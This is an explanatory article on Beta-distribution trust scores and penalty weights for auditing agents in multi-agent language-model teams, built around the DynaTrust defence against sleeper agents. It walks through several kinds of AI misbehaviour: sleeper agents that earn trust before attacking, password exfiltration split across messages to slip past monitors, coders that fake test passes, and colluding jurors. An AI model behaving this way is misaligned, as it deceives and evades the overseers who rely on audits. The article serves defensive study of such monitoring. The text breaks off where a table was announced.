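# Beta-distribution trust scores with heavier penalties for unsafe behaviour in multi-agent language-model systems

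## Why teams of language-model agents keep trust scores

In a team of language-model agents, a trust score is a number between 0 and 1 that the system keeps for each member and updates with evidence of that member's conduct. A member whose score falls far enough loses its influence over the team's work. One way to compute the score represents each member's reliability by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, and gives an unsafe act many times the weight of a safe one. This method is meant to address the security risk that an agent may do good work for a long time and then turn harmful.

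An agent here is a language model with a role, a memory and tools, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents working on a common task. In a small software team, for example, a manager agent reads the client's request and splits it into pieces, a coder writes the program files, a reviewer reads the coder's changes and asks for corrections, and a tester runs the program and reports what breaks. All four may run on the same model, but they differ in their instructions, their tools and which agents they can write to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes its teams in similar terms and adds that the agents share neither their reasoning nor their chat history. The tester learns about the coder's work only through messages and files in a shared folder.

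Some firms already run such teams at a scale that no person could supervise line by line. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes an investment fund's in-house tool that runs between two and more than a hundred copies of Anthropic's model Claude on one development machine. A short text message to the manager process adds a new worker within seconds. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) reports that a swarm of planner and worker agents at the coding company Cursor peaks at about 1,000 saved code changes per second. Companies are more cautious with commercial products. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the company's own agent teams as experimental and switched off by default.

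### How one member harms the rest

Agents in a team can spread errors through the same messages they use to cooperate. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one faulty agent at a time in six multi-agent systems without telling the other agents. Average performance fell by 5.5% where a higher-level agent compared the answers of several subordinates, by 10.5% where all agents talked to each other as equals, and by 23.7% where each agent passed its work to the next. Of the four tasks, writing code had the largest drop, at 22.6%. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the ordering of the structures probably matters more than the percentages.

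Newer models can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small coding models until they learned to cheat by writing code that makes the automatic tests report a pass without solving the problem. They then gave some of this code to clean agents as reference material for other tasks. When given ten references from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed cheat in 84.9% of its submissions. GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.4% under the same conditions, although its rate rose once it could revise failed attempts. The cheating also spread through a shared memory and through written plans that a clean coder carried out.

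The other members of a team may not notice a harmful agent and step in. Srinivasan and colleagues asked a team of cooperative agents, one manager and eight coders, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and compared it with one built by a single agent on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower on safety; with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams tended to stay inside their assigned module, tested the whole program less often and explained away the problems they did find. Neither a group chat nor mutual review reliably closed the gap. If cooperative agents let accidental harm through in this way, they are a weak defence against deliberate harm.

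Inspecting the final output is also not enough. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) points out that when one agent silently drops a constraint, the output can look correct even though the chain of work behind it has gone wrong. This is a reason to check the interactions between agents as they happen.

### Agents that wait for a trigger

A compromised agent acts harmfully because of a hidden trigger, an injected instruction or a corrupted memory. Training may have left the trigger in the model, and the instruction may arrive in a document the agent reads for its work. The hardest case is the sleeper agent, which behaves normally until some condition is met. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, assume an adversary that does routine work, gains the team's trust, and attacks only when a particular pattern of query appears. Repeating a test that lacks this pattern will not reveal the attack.

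Once the trigger has appeared, there is harmful behaviour to detect, but it may be spread over several messages. Suppose the coder in the software team tries to leak passwords. In one message it adds a function that collects the program's settings, including passwords. In a later message it adds an error log that records those settings, and in a third it sends the log to an outside address "for diagnostics". Legitimate programs do all of these things, so a stateless check, which judges each message without using earlier ones, can pass every step. Li and colleagues blame this weakness for the poor performance of AgentShield, an earlier defence, against sleeper agents.

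A trust score supplies only part of the missing memory, because it records only the audit's verdicts. If the audit labels all three of the coder's messages safe, the coder's score goes up three times. The history helps when the audit catches at least some of the harmful steps, because each one it catches then counts against the agent in later decisions.

How much that memory helps depends on the attack. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a stateless monitor with a guardian agent that takes past actions into account. Both cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on a coding task with several issues to fix, but neither measurably protected against agents that secretly cooperated. The attacks followed fixed templates, and an attacker who adapts to the monitor would be a harder test of the stateless design.

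Remembering good conduct also creates a risk. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) considers a sleeper agent that cooperates in order to be trusted with dangerous tools. If a system grants privileges based on a long clean record, the most patient attackers get the most access.

### The loop of audit, score and action

All of these schemes use the same loop. An agent does something that another member will rely on, such as sending an instruction or submitting code. An audit labels that interaction safe or unsafe. The label moves the agent's score up or down, and the new score determines what the agent may do next.

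Designers fill in the steps differently. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) the audit is a set of questions with known answers. A warm-up round fixes each agent's starting influence as the square of its share of correct answers, so that an agent with 80% correct starts at 0.64, and the system then rechecks the agents on a random 20% of later questions, in case one of them changes its behaviour. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, grade the answer of the whole team and divide the credit. Each agent starts at a credibility of, for example, 0.5, and after every question the system multiplies that number by

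1 + (learning rate × the agent's contribution × the team's reward),

where the reward runs from −1 for a misleading answer to +1 for a good one. With a learning rate of 0.5, an agent that contributed 0.4 of a thoroughly bad answer goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40. The score then sets how much the agent's next answer counts.

Nipu and colleagues instead use trust to control permissions. Their system recalculates an agent's trust at every step and lets the agent keep access to a tool only while its trust meets that tool's threshold, so reading a file can require less trust than deleting one. They keep five separate scores per agent because, they argue, a single score can hide the fact that an agent cooperates well but gets facts wrong.

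The loop can fail when acting on trust scores reduces the evidence available for later audits. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, simulated agents that choose partners by reputation and rate them afterwards. When the agents chose partners at random, the system identified the liars perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 is a combined measure of misses and false alarms, and 1 is the best score). When a strict filter allowed only partners with a good and well-established score, F1 fell to 0.07. The filter kept agents from interacting with the liars, so no one gathered the evidence needed to identify them.

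A bad audit can also send work to an agent that cheats. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four coders, partly on their record of passed tests. Several coordinators picked the cheating coder more often than they picked an honest version of the same model, because the cheating coder had the better record. The selection process worked as designed, but it relied on labels that the coder could fake.

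### DynaTrust's auditors and jury

DynaTrust, Li and colleagues' defence against sleeper agents, applies the loop to the instructions agents send one another. It splits the audit into a stage that takes little compute and one that takes a lot.

The Fast Auditor, a small language model with a safety prompt, screens each instruction first, using little compute. The experiments used a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, running locally. The Fast Auditor sorts instructions into benign, ambiguous or harmful. Those it confidently judges benign go straight to the recipient, and the rest go to a jury. Most traffic in a working team is routine, so the jury is seldom needed. The jury can overturn the Fast Auditor's false alarms, but it never receives the harmful instructions that the Fast Auditor confidently judges benign.

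To form a jury, DynaTrust looks for agents whose roles fit the subject of the instruction, leaves out those with low trust scores, and gives the rest a new role as judges. Each juror *j* returns a risk rating *S* between 0 and 1 and a statement of its own confidence *C*, also between 0 and 1. DynaTrust turns the rating into a yes-or-no vote *D*: 1 (harmful) if *S* is above a strict threshold, for which Li and colleagues give 0.85 as an example, and 0 otherwise. The weight of the vote is the juror's current trust score times its stated confidence, *w* = *T* × *C*. The risk of the instruction *Q* is then the share of the total weight that lies behind the harmful votes:

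Risk(*Q*) = (sum of *D* × *w* over all jurors) / (sum of *w* over all jurors + ε)

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents a division by zero. Suppose the coder sends the instruction to forward the error log to an outside address, and three agents judge it, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Juror | Trust *T* | Confidence *C* | Risk rating *S* | Vote *D* | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
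| Reviewer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9025 |
| Tester | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4500 |
| Second coder | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4200 |

The weights add up to 1.7725, and only the reviewer voted harmful, so Risk(*Q*) = 0.9025 / 1.7725 ≈ 0.51. Counting the votes equally would give 1/3. Li and colleagues don't specify the Risk(*Q*) cutoff at which DynaTrust blocks an instruction. With a cutoff of one half, the weighted vote would narrowly block this one, and the equal count would let it pass.

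If the second coder in the example had the reviewer's trust score of 0.95, its weight would rise to 0.665 and the risk would drop to 0.45, below one half, so its poor record decides the case. But each juror reports its own confidence, and the formula does not check it. If the second coder kept its original trust score but claimed complete certainty, its weight would rise from 0.42 to 0.60 and the risk would drop to 0.46, also below one half. The trust score limits this effect, because a juror's weight can never exceed it, but an overconfident juror still gains influence at the expense of a modest one.

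Converting ratings to yes-or-no votes also discards information. The tester rated the instruction 0.60, more likely harmful than not, but its vote counts as "not harmful". Averaging the raw ratings with the same weights would give a risk of 0.66 instead of 0.51. Three jurors could even rate an instruction at 0.80 each and the formula would return a risk of zero. A high threshold protects honest agents from overcautious jurors, but it also means a juror must be quite certain of harm before its vote counts against an agent.

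These methods depend on most of the trusted jurors being honest. Li and colleagues concede that a coordinated group of malicious agents could dominate one area of expertise and vouch for each other. In a simulation by Chard and colleagues, groups of colluding raters were easy to detect while they were a minority, but detection collapsed soon after they no longer were.

The verdict then changes the audited agent's trust score, and an unsafe act counts far more than a safe one. If the score falls below the isolation threshold, for which Li and colleagues suggest 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off from the team and replaces it with a fresh copy that has the same role and a clean memory.

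### Two simpler policies

A trust score is worth its added complexity only if it works better than two policies that need no arithmetic. The simpler one is to count every agent's vote equally and let the majority decide, regardless of how the agents behaved in the past. This works well while most of the team is reliable. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it in a team of five agents, three of them hostile. Weighting agents by credibility gave better answers than majority voting, which still came second among the methods they compared. The agents ran on small models of three to seven billion parameters and a larger model graded the answers, so the result depends on a grader that the hostile agents could not corrupt.

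The other policy is to isolate an agent at its first flagged act. This gives a sleeper no second attempt, but it relies entirely on the audit. Language models make mistakes without malice, and audits mislabel honest work. If an audit wrongly flags one honest act in fifty, an honest agent has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64%, of being isolated within its first fifty audits. In Li and colleagues' experiments, immediate isolation stopped slightly more attacks than DynaTrust did, but the team completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. Immediate isolation may therefore suit a team that can delete a customer's database better than one that drafts code for later review.

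## Trust as a Beta belief updated from audits

A team has to infer an agent's reliability from audit results, each either safe or unsafe. The Beta method treats reliability as an unknown number *p*, the chance that the agent's next interaction will be rated safe in an audit. It represents the belief about *p* as a Beta distribution, a probability curve that is higher at values of *p* that fit the evidence better. The trust score is the mean of this distribution.

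### How one audit changes the belief

The Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, both greater than zero. Its density, the height of the curve at each value of *p*, is

f(*p*) = Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α) × Γ(β)) × *p*ᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a positive whole number *n*, Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)!. The gamma factor only scales the curve so that the area under it is 1. The two powers determine the shape, with a larger α pushing the curve towards 1 and a larger β pushing it towards 0. When α and β are both 1, the exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so every value of *p* is equally plausible.

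The mean and variance are

*T* = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1)) = *T*(1 − *T*) / (α + β + 1)

If the team knew *p*, the chance of a safe result next time would be *p*. Since it doesn't, it averages *p* over the curve, which gives *T*. The last form of the variance shows that, for a given score, the variance shrinks as α + β grows. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far *p* typically lies from *T*.

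Each audit result changes the curve by Bayes' rule: multiply the old height at each *p* by the chance that an agent with that *p* would have produced the result, then rescale the area to 1. A safe result has chance *p* and an unsafe one has chance 1 − *p*, so, leaving out the constants:

- after a safe result: *p* × *p*ᵅ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹ = *p*ᵅ(1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹
- after an unsafe result: (1 − *p*) × *p*ᵅ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹ = *p*ᵅ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵝ

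A safe result changes Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + 1, β), and an unsafe result changes it to Beta(α, β + 1), so we can update the belief without computing an integral. The same rule works for a batch of results. In an election example from *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, a campaign starts with Beta(45, 55) and finds 30 supporters among 50 voters. The update gives Beta(75, 75), which raises the campaign's estimate of the candidate's support from 45% to 50%.

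The Beta belief depends only on the totals of safe and unsafe results, not on their order or the reason the audits stopped. *Conjugate priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) compares a player who tosses a coin exactly five times with one who tosses until the first tails. Both get four heads and one tails, and both must end with the same belief. Likewise, a team that audits five interactions and a team that audits until the first unsafe one reach the same belief if their totals match. This is convenient, but it also gives an agent whose only unsafe act was its latest the same score as one whose only unsafe act was its first.

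### The same score with different evidence

Suppose a new agent starts at Beta(1, 1) and its first eight audits give seven safe results and one unsafe. The belief is now Beta(8, 2), with density 72*p*⁷(1 − *p*) and a score of 8/10 = 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use the same numbers and call 0.8 the "most likely" value, though strictly it is the mean. The density peaks at 7/8 = 0.875, which is also the observed share of safe results. The mean is lower because the Beta(1, 1) prior acts like one extra safe result and one extra unsafe result.

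An agent with 79 safe and 19 unsafe results, from the same start, has Beta(80, 20) and also scores 0.8. The team knows far more about this second agent:

| | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(80, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Probability that *p* is below 0.7 | 20% | about 1% |
| Score after one more unsafe result | 0.73 | 0.79 |

A system that stored only the 0.8 could not compute the next update, because the new score could be 0.73 or 0.79 depending on the counts. Li and colleagues' DynaTrust stores both counts, but every part of it that acts on trust uses only the mean. If these two agents sat on a jury and stated equal confidence, their votes would have equal weight. A newcomer at Beta(1, 1) and an agent with 50 safe and 50 unsafe results also both score 0.5, although the newcomer may be excellent and the other agent almost certainly is not.

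Some recent designs use more of the Beta distribution than its mean. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps α + β alongside the mean as a measure of how much evidence supports the score. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, promotes agents based on both their score and their number of interactions, and starts newcomers on low-stakes topics. It also shrinks each agent's α and β over time. For instance, halving Beta(80, 20) to Beta(40, 10) leaves the score at 0.8 but raises the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.056.

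*MDForge* (2026), a system in which expert agents vote on the design of molecular simulations, weights each expert by the mean of its Beta distribution. In one variant, it instead draws a random weight from that distribution for every trial. An expert at Beta(8, 2) would sometimes get a weight below 0.7 and sometimes one above 0.9, while an expert at Beta(80, 20) would stay close to 0.8. Random draws are useful for trying out experts with short records. They seem less suitable for security, because an agent with a short record will sometimes get more influence than that record supports. A cautious team could instead subtract one standard deviation from the mean, which would give the two experts weights of 0.68 and 0.76.

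### From online trade to teams of agents

Jøsang and Ismail designed their system for online trade between strangers, where a lawsuit often costs more than the goods. They observe that reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one large fraud, and a sleeper agent exploits a trust score in the same way. In one case, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly by honest sales, but the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

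Customers are often partly satisfied, so the 2002 system accepts feedback in fractions. Each rating consists of an amount *r* of satisfaction and an amount *s* of dissatisfaction, and the totals give α = *r* + 1 and β = *s* + 1. A lukewarm customer can report 0.5 and 0.5. The sum *r* + *s* is the weight of the rating, and the operator can tie it to the value of the sale so that a seller can't build a reputation quickly on cheap items. Fifty perfect ratings of weight 1 give a score of 51/52 ≈ 0.98, while fifty of weight 0.1 give only 6/7 ≈ 0.86. For a given transaction, good and bad outcomes carry the same weight, with no special penalty for bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail also included ways to forget old feedback and to discount feedback from raters with poor reputations.

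Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, objected to that discount. They studied networks without a central operator, where devices share files or forward each other's traffic and some misbehave. A device can forward every packet and still send false reports about its neighbours, so good conduct is poor evidence of truthful reporting. Each device in their system therefore keeps two Beta beliefs about every other device that matters to it, one about conduct and one about truthfulness. Their α counts misbehaviour, so a high mean is bad. If a report comes from a device without a record of truthfulness, the receiver uses it only if it roughly agrees with the receiver's existing belief.

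The same objection applies to DynaTrust's jury. DynaTrust weights each juror's vote by the trust it earned through its own instructions, but a coder that sends harmless instructions may still judge other agents carelessly or dishonestly. A second score for the accuracy of past votes would address this, provided the team later learns which votes were right.

Language models can now do the counting. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly, and after each round a language model reads the public transcript and counts the positive and negative events. Ordinary code then computes the mean, so the model can't get the arithmetic wrong. But the model still decides what counts as a positive event, and the score's accuracy depends on those decisions.

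### What the counting takes for granted

Adding one to α or β is the exact Bayesian update if the results are independent, *p* stays constant, the labels are correct, and a single *p* covers all of the agent's work. None of these assumptions holds well for language-model agents.

Independence means that, for a given *p*, one result carries no information about the next. This is a reasonable assumption for voters polled separately, but less so for an agent working in a loop. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in language-model agents, describes how each action produces an observation that enters the agent's context, which then shapes the next action. One poisoned document can spoil every later step of a task, and ten harmless messages about one easy task are not really ten separate tests.

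Suppose an agent completes eight tasks with ten audited messages each. Every message is safe in seven of the tasks and unsafe in the eighth. Counting messages gives Beta(71, 11), with a score of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Counting tasks gives Beta(8, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.12. Because the messages within a task are all alike, counting them separately makes the standard deviation about a third of what it should be. Auditing one randomly chosen message per task would avoid most of this problem but would miss many harmful messages.

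Sleeper agents are designed to violate the assumption that *p* is constant. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen call the Beta model static because of this assumption and propose a hidden Markov model, in which an agent can move between unseen states with different chances of success. Liu (2018), in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*, shows that a more general model reduces to the Beta model when the trust value is assumed to stay constant over time. Even an agent without a trigger has no single *p*, because its behaviour depends on what it reads. *SoK* ranks material from the open internet well below the user's instructions, so a coding agent that starts to consult outside web pages has probably become riskier even though its model is the same.

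Plain counting reacts very slowly to such a change. An agent with 98 safe results and no unsafe ones has a Beta(99, 1) belief and a score of 0.99. If it turns harmful and the audit catches every act from then on, its score drops below 0.5 only at the 99th unsafe result. It drops below 0.3, the isolation threshold Li and colleagues suggest, at the 231st. Two common remedies are forgetting old results and giving unsafe ones extra weight, both of which depart from the exact Bayesian rule for a constant *p*.

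The formula treats audit labels as correct, so the score estimates the chance that the audit will *judge* an interaction safe. When the audit makes mistakes, this differs from the chance that the interaction *is* safe. More audits of the same quality make the team more certain of the estimate without correcting this error. The labels also don't record severity, so a leaked password and a harmless breach of a formatting rule each add one to β if the audit labels both unsafe. Liu describes an extension that uses the Dirichlet distribution to keep a separate count for each of several grades of outcome.

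Using a single *p* for all tasks conflicts with Jøsang's argument, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, that trust always has a scope. A mother may trust a friend with childcare, and the friend may trust a mechanic with car repairs, but that gives the mother no reason to leave her child with the mechanic. Suppose an agent has 90 audited drafting jobs, 89 of them safe, and 10 jobs on a live database, 5 of them safe. Starting from a flat prior, pooling the results gives a score of 95/102 ≈ 0.93. Separate scores would be 0.98 for drafting and 0.50 for the database. The pooled score hides the agent's poor database record, which matters most when deciding whether to give it database access. The drawback of separate scores is that each rests on less evidence, only ten audits in the case of the database.

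Jøsang also distinguishes how reliable something is from the decision to rely on it. A person may refuse to climb down an old rope in a fire drill but use it in a real fire, because the rope is just as weak but the alternative is worse. Nipu and colleagues set a separate trust threshold for each tool, which fits this distinction.

### The score is not the probability of compromise

A trust score of 0.99 estimates that the audit will judge 99% of the agent's interactions safe. It does not mean that the agent has a 1% chance of being compromised. Whether the agent has a hidden trigger is a yes-or-no fact about it, and the probability that it has one can be far from 1%.

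Suppose one agent is honest but makes an unsafe mistake at random in 1% of its interactions. Another is a sleeper that does harm whenever its trigger appears, which happens in 1% of its interactions, and never otherwise. Both have *p* = 0.99, and after 1,000 audits each would typically have about ten unsafe results and a score near 0.989. If the triggers arrive at random, the two series of labels look alike, and collecting more labels will not distinguish the agents. If the team initially thought that one agent in twenty was compromised, and these are the only two possibilities, the labels should leave that estimate at 5%. To tell the agents apart, the team has to look at what the unsafe interactions had in common, which the counts do not record.

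The numbers also diverge when honest agents never slip. Keep the sleeper and the 5% estimate, and assume perfect audits. A sleeper gets through 50 interactions without meeting its trigger with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. After 50 safe results, the probability of compromise is therefore

0.05 × 0.605 / (0.05 × 0.605 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 3.1%

Meanwhile, the score has risen from 0.5 to 51/52 ≈ 0.98. If the 51st result is unsafe, the probability of compromise jumps to 100%, because under these assumptions only a sleeper could have produced it, but the score falls only to 51/53 ≈ 0.96. If the attacker can hold back the trigger until a chosen moment, the 50 safe results were no evidence against compromise, and its estimated probability should have stayed at 5% until the attack.

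The attacker may also control how often the trigger appears, and *p* is an average over the interactions the agent receives. An attacker who starts putting the trigger in every message moves the sleeper's *p* from 0.99 to 0 without altering the agent. Even a steady attack can leave a plain score high. Li and colleagues mixed ordinary programming problems with attack triggers at a ratio of five to one in their experiments. A sleeper that received this mix and did harm on every trigger would be safe five times out of six. With perfect audits and equal weight for safe and unsafe results, its score would settle near 0.83, so the team would not isolate it at a threshold of 0.3.

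## Counting unsafe acts more heavily than safe ones

To bring down the score of an agent like this sleeper, DynaTrust makes each unsafe result add more to the Beta counts than a safe one. Li and colleagues update the counts after each audit as follows:

- after a safe result, α becomes α + *c*
- after an unsafe result, β becomes β + *c* × Ψ

The penalty weight Ψ (psi) is the number of safe interactions that one unsafe interaction counts for. The context weight *c* is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks such as writing code, so audits of those tasks move the score more. The score is still the mean of the Beta distribution. Li and colleagues require Ψ to be much larger than 1 but report no value for it, so the values of 10 and 50 used below are illustrative.

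Consider an agent at Beta(20, 1), with a score of 20/21 ≈ 0.95, that commits one unsafe act in a task with *c* = 1:

| Penalty weight Ψ | New belief | New score | Safe interactions needed to regain the old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(20, 2) | 0.91 | 20 |
| 10 | Beta(20, 11) | 0.65 | 200 |
| 50 | Beta(20, 51) | 0.28 | 1,000 |

At a penalty weight of 50, this one act lowers the agent's score below the suggested isolation threshold of 0.3. At a weight of 10, the agent loses about a third of its score and stays in the team. In a task with *c* = 3, the same weight would lower the score to 20/51 ≈ 0.39.

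### The fall and the way back

Write *N* for α + β, the total evidence before the unsafe act. The act leaves α alone and adds *c*Ψ to the total, so

new score = α / (*N* + *c*Ψ) = *T* × *N* / (*N* + *c*Ψ)

The size of the fall therefore depends on how long the agent's record is compared with *c*Ψ. An agent at Beta(200, 10) also has a score of 0.95, but it has ten times the evidence, so one unsafe act at Ψ = 10 lowers its score only to 200/220 ≈ 0.91. With *c* = 1, a single unsafe act isolates an agent only if the penalty weight Ψ exceeds α/τ − *N*, where τ is the isolation threshold. If τ = 0.3, the weight must be at least 46 for the agent at Beta(20, 1) and at least 457 for the one at Beta(200, 10).

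Li and colleagues write that one malicious action can make trust collapse if the audit is confident of it. Under the formula, this holds only for agents with short records. The agent at Beta(99, 1), which dropped below 0.3 only at its 231st unsafe act, would do so at the 24th with a penalty weight of 10 and at the fifth with a weight of 50. With any fixed weight, the longer a sleeper works honestly before its first attack, the more attacks it can make before its score falls below 0.3.

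The number *n* of safe interactions that restores the old score follows from setting the two scores equal, again with *c* = 1:

(α + *n*) / (*N* + Ψ + *n*) = α / *N*

Multiplying out leaves *n*β = αΨ, so

*n* = Ψ × α/β = Ψ × *T* / (1 − *T*)

where *T* is the score before the unsafe act. For *T* = 20/21, the fraction *T* / (1 − *T*) is 20, which gives the 20, 200 and 1,000 in the table. The length of the record has dropped out. The agent at Beta(200, 10) falls much less than the one at Beta(20, 1), but at Ψ = 10 it also needs 200 safe interactions to get back. High scores take longest to regain: 990 safe interactions for an agent at 0.99, against 10 for an agent at 0.5. The context weight cancels if it stays the same throughout. An agent that does harm in a task with *c* = 3 and recovers on tasks with *c* = 1 needs three times as many.

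An agent can become useful again long before it regains its old score. From Beta(20, 11), it reaches 0.8 after 24 safe interactions, 0.9 after 79, and its old score after 200. If the team requires a score of 0.8 for access to a database, the agent loses access until it has completed 24 safe interactions.

Li and colleagues want trust to build slowly and fall quickly, and a Beta score with equal weights already behaves this way for trusted agents. At Beta(20, 1), a safe result raises the score by 0.002 and an unsafe one lowers it by 0.043, twenty times as much. In general, the ratio of the drop to the rise is α/β, so unsafe results move any score above one half more than safe results do, and the penalty weight widens this gap.

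### Where the score settles

Suppose the audits judge an agent safe at a constant rate ρ, and *c* = 1. Over *n* audits, α grows by about *n*ρ and β by about *n*Ψ(1 − ρ). Once *n* is large, the starting values hardly matter and the score approaches

ρ / (ρ + Ψ(1 − ρ))

Nipu and colleagues prove this for a system that also forgets, multiplying both counts by a forgetting factor γ before each update. The expected counts stop changing when forgetting removes as much as new evidence adds, which happens at α = ρ/(1 − γ) and β = Ψ(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels in the mean, so the rate of forgetting doesn't affect where the score settles. With ρ = 0.9 and Ψ = 3, the mean is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and their simulation agrees closely with the formula. The proof concerns the ratio of the expected counts, and with strong forgetting the actual score keeps moving around that value.

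| Share of interactions judged safe | Ψ = 1 | Ψ = 3 | Ψ = 10 | Ψ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The bottom row shows a sleeper agent that attacks in one interaction out of six. At a penalty weight of 10, its score settles at 0.33, slightly above the isolation threshold of 0.3. The score settles below the threshold only if the weight exceeds about 11.7. But at a weight of 50, an agent that passes 95% of its audits also ends up below 0.3, so false flags limit how large the weight can be.

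With any penalty weight above 1, the score no longer estimates how often the agent is safe. An agent that passes nine audits out of ten can score 0.47, which a reader could mistake for "safe about half the time".

### The same decisions with equal weights

A heavy penalty can seem to judge agents by a different standard from a plain count, but for a yes-or-no decision it is equivalent to a stricter threshold. The proof is short. Let *S* be the total context weight of an agent's safe results so far and *U* the total for its unsafe results. Starting from α0 and β0, the ratio of the two counts is

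*T* / (1 − *T*) = (α0 + *S*) / (β0 + Ψ*U*) = (1/Ψ) × (α0 + *S*) / (β0/Ψ + *U*)

The last fraction is the ratio α/β for the same audit results counted with equal weights from a start at Beta(α0, β0/Ψ). Call the mean of that belief *E*, the equal-weight score. Then *T*/(1 − *T*) is *E*/(1 − *E*) divided by Ψ, and solving for *T* gives

*T* = *E* / (*E* + Ψ(1 − *E*))

So the weighted score is a fixed increasing function of the equal-weight score. *T* is below a threshold τ exactly when *E* is below Ψτ / (Ψτ + 1 − τ). For τ = 0.3 and Ψ = 10, the equivalent threshold for *E* is 3/3.7 ≈ 0.81. A team that uses this penalty and isolates agents below 0.3 therefore makes the same decisions as a team that counts safe and unsafe acts equally and isolates agents below about 0.81.

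The agent at Beta(20, 1) and its equal-weight counterpart, which starts at Beta(20, 0.1), can be used to check the equivalence. After four unsafe acts, their scores are 0.33 and 0.83, both above their respective thresholds. After the fifth, the scores are 0.28 and 0.80, both below. Forgetting preserves the equivalence as long as the system multiplies both counts by the same factor.

Machine-learning practitioners use the same exchange between weights and thresholds. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a software package for training classifiers, gives a formula that Elkan proved in 2001. Moving the threshold for a class from *t*0 to *t* has the same effect as multiplying the weight of that class by

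(1 − *t*)/*t* × *t*0/(1 − *t*0)

If "unsafe" is the class being predicted, isolating an agent whose trust is below 0.3 means acting when the estimated chance of an unsafe result is above 0.7. A trust threshold of 0.81 means acting when that chance is above 0.19. The formula then gives (0.81/0.19) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 10, which is the penalty weight.

An isolation threshold means little without the penalty weight, Ψ. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to an equal-weight threshold of 0.81 if Ψ is 10 and 0.96 if Ψ is 50. Li and colleagues give only the 0.3 threshold, so a reader can't tell how strict their system is.

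### What the weight still changes

The penalty weight has its own effects when a system uses the score for anything other than comparison with a single threshold. Suppose two jurors in DynaTrust's trust-weighted jury have equal-weight scores of 0.90 and disagree with a third at 0.99, and all three are fully confident. With equal weights, the two outvote the third by 1.80 to 0.99. With a penalty weight of 50, their scores become 0.15, 0.15 and 0.66, and the third juror wins by 0.66 to 0.31. The penalty weight also changes the result when Nipu and colleagues discount one kind of trust for weakness in another. If the first depends fully on the second, two scores of 0.90 give 0.81 with equal weights, but at Ψ = 3 both scores fall to 0.75 and give 0.56.

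The weight also changes what the starting belief means. At Ψ = 10, a start at Beta(1, 1), with its apparently neutral score of 0.5, is equivalent to starting at Beta(1, 0.1) with equal weights, which has a mean of 0.91. A team that combines a Beta(1, 1) start with a heavy penalty is in practice optimistic about new agents but holds them to a strict standard.

The heavier weight also makes the spread of the distribution misleading. Take an agent with 90 safe and 10 unsafe results, starting from Beta(1, 1). With equal weights the belief is Beta(91, 11), with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With Ψ = 10 it is Beta(91, 101), with a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The second distribution is narrow but wrong about how often the agent is safe. The observed rate of 0.90 lies about twelve standard deviations above its mean, because the rule counts ten unsafe results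 as a hundred. A team that wants to subtract a standard deviation from the score, as a margin for limited evidence, should compute that standard deviation from the unweighted counts.

What the weight cannot do is make the audit results more informative. Compare an honest agent that is unsafe in 2% of its interactions with a sleeper that is unsafe in one out of six, and assume perfect audits. Both start at Beta(1, 1), and the team compares their scores with 0.3 once, after twelve audits. The second column gives an equal-weight threshold, also from a start at Beta(1, 1), that leads to the same decisions:

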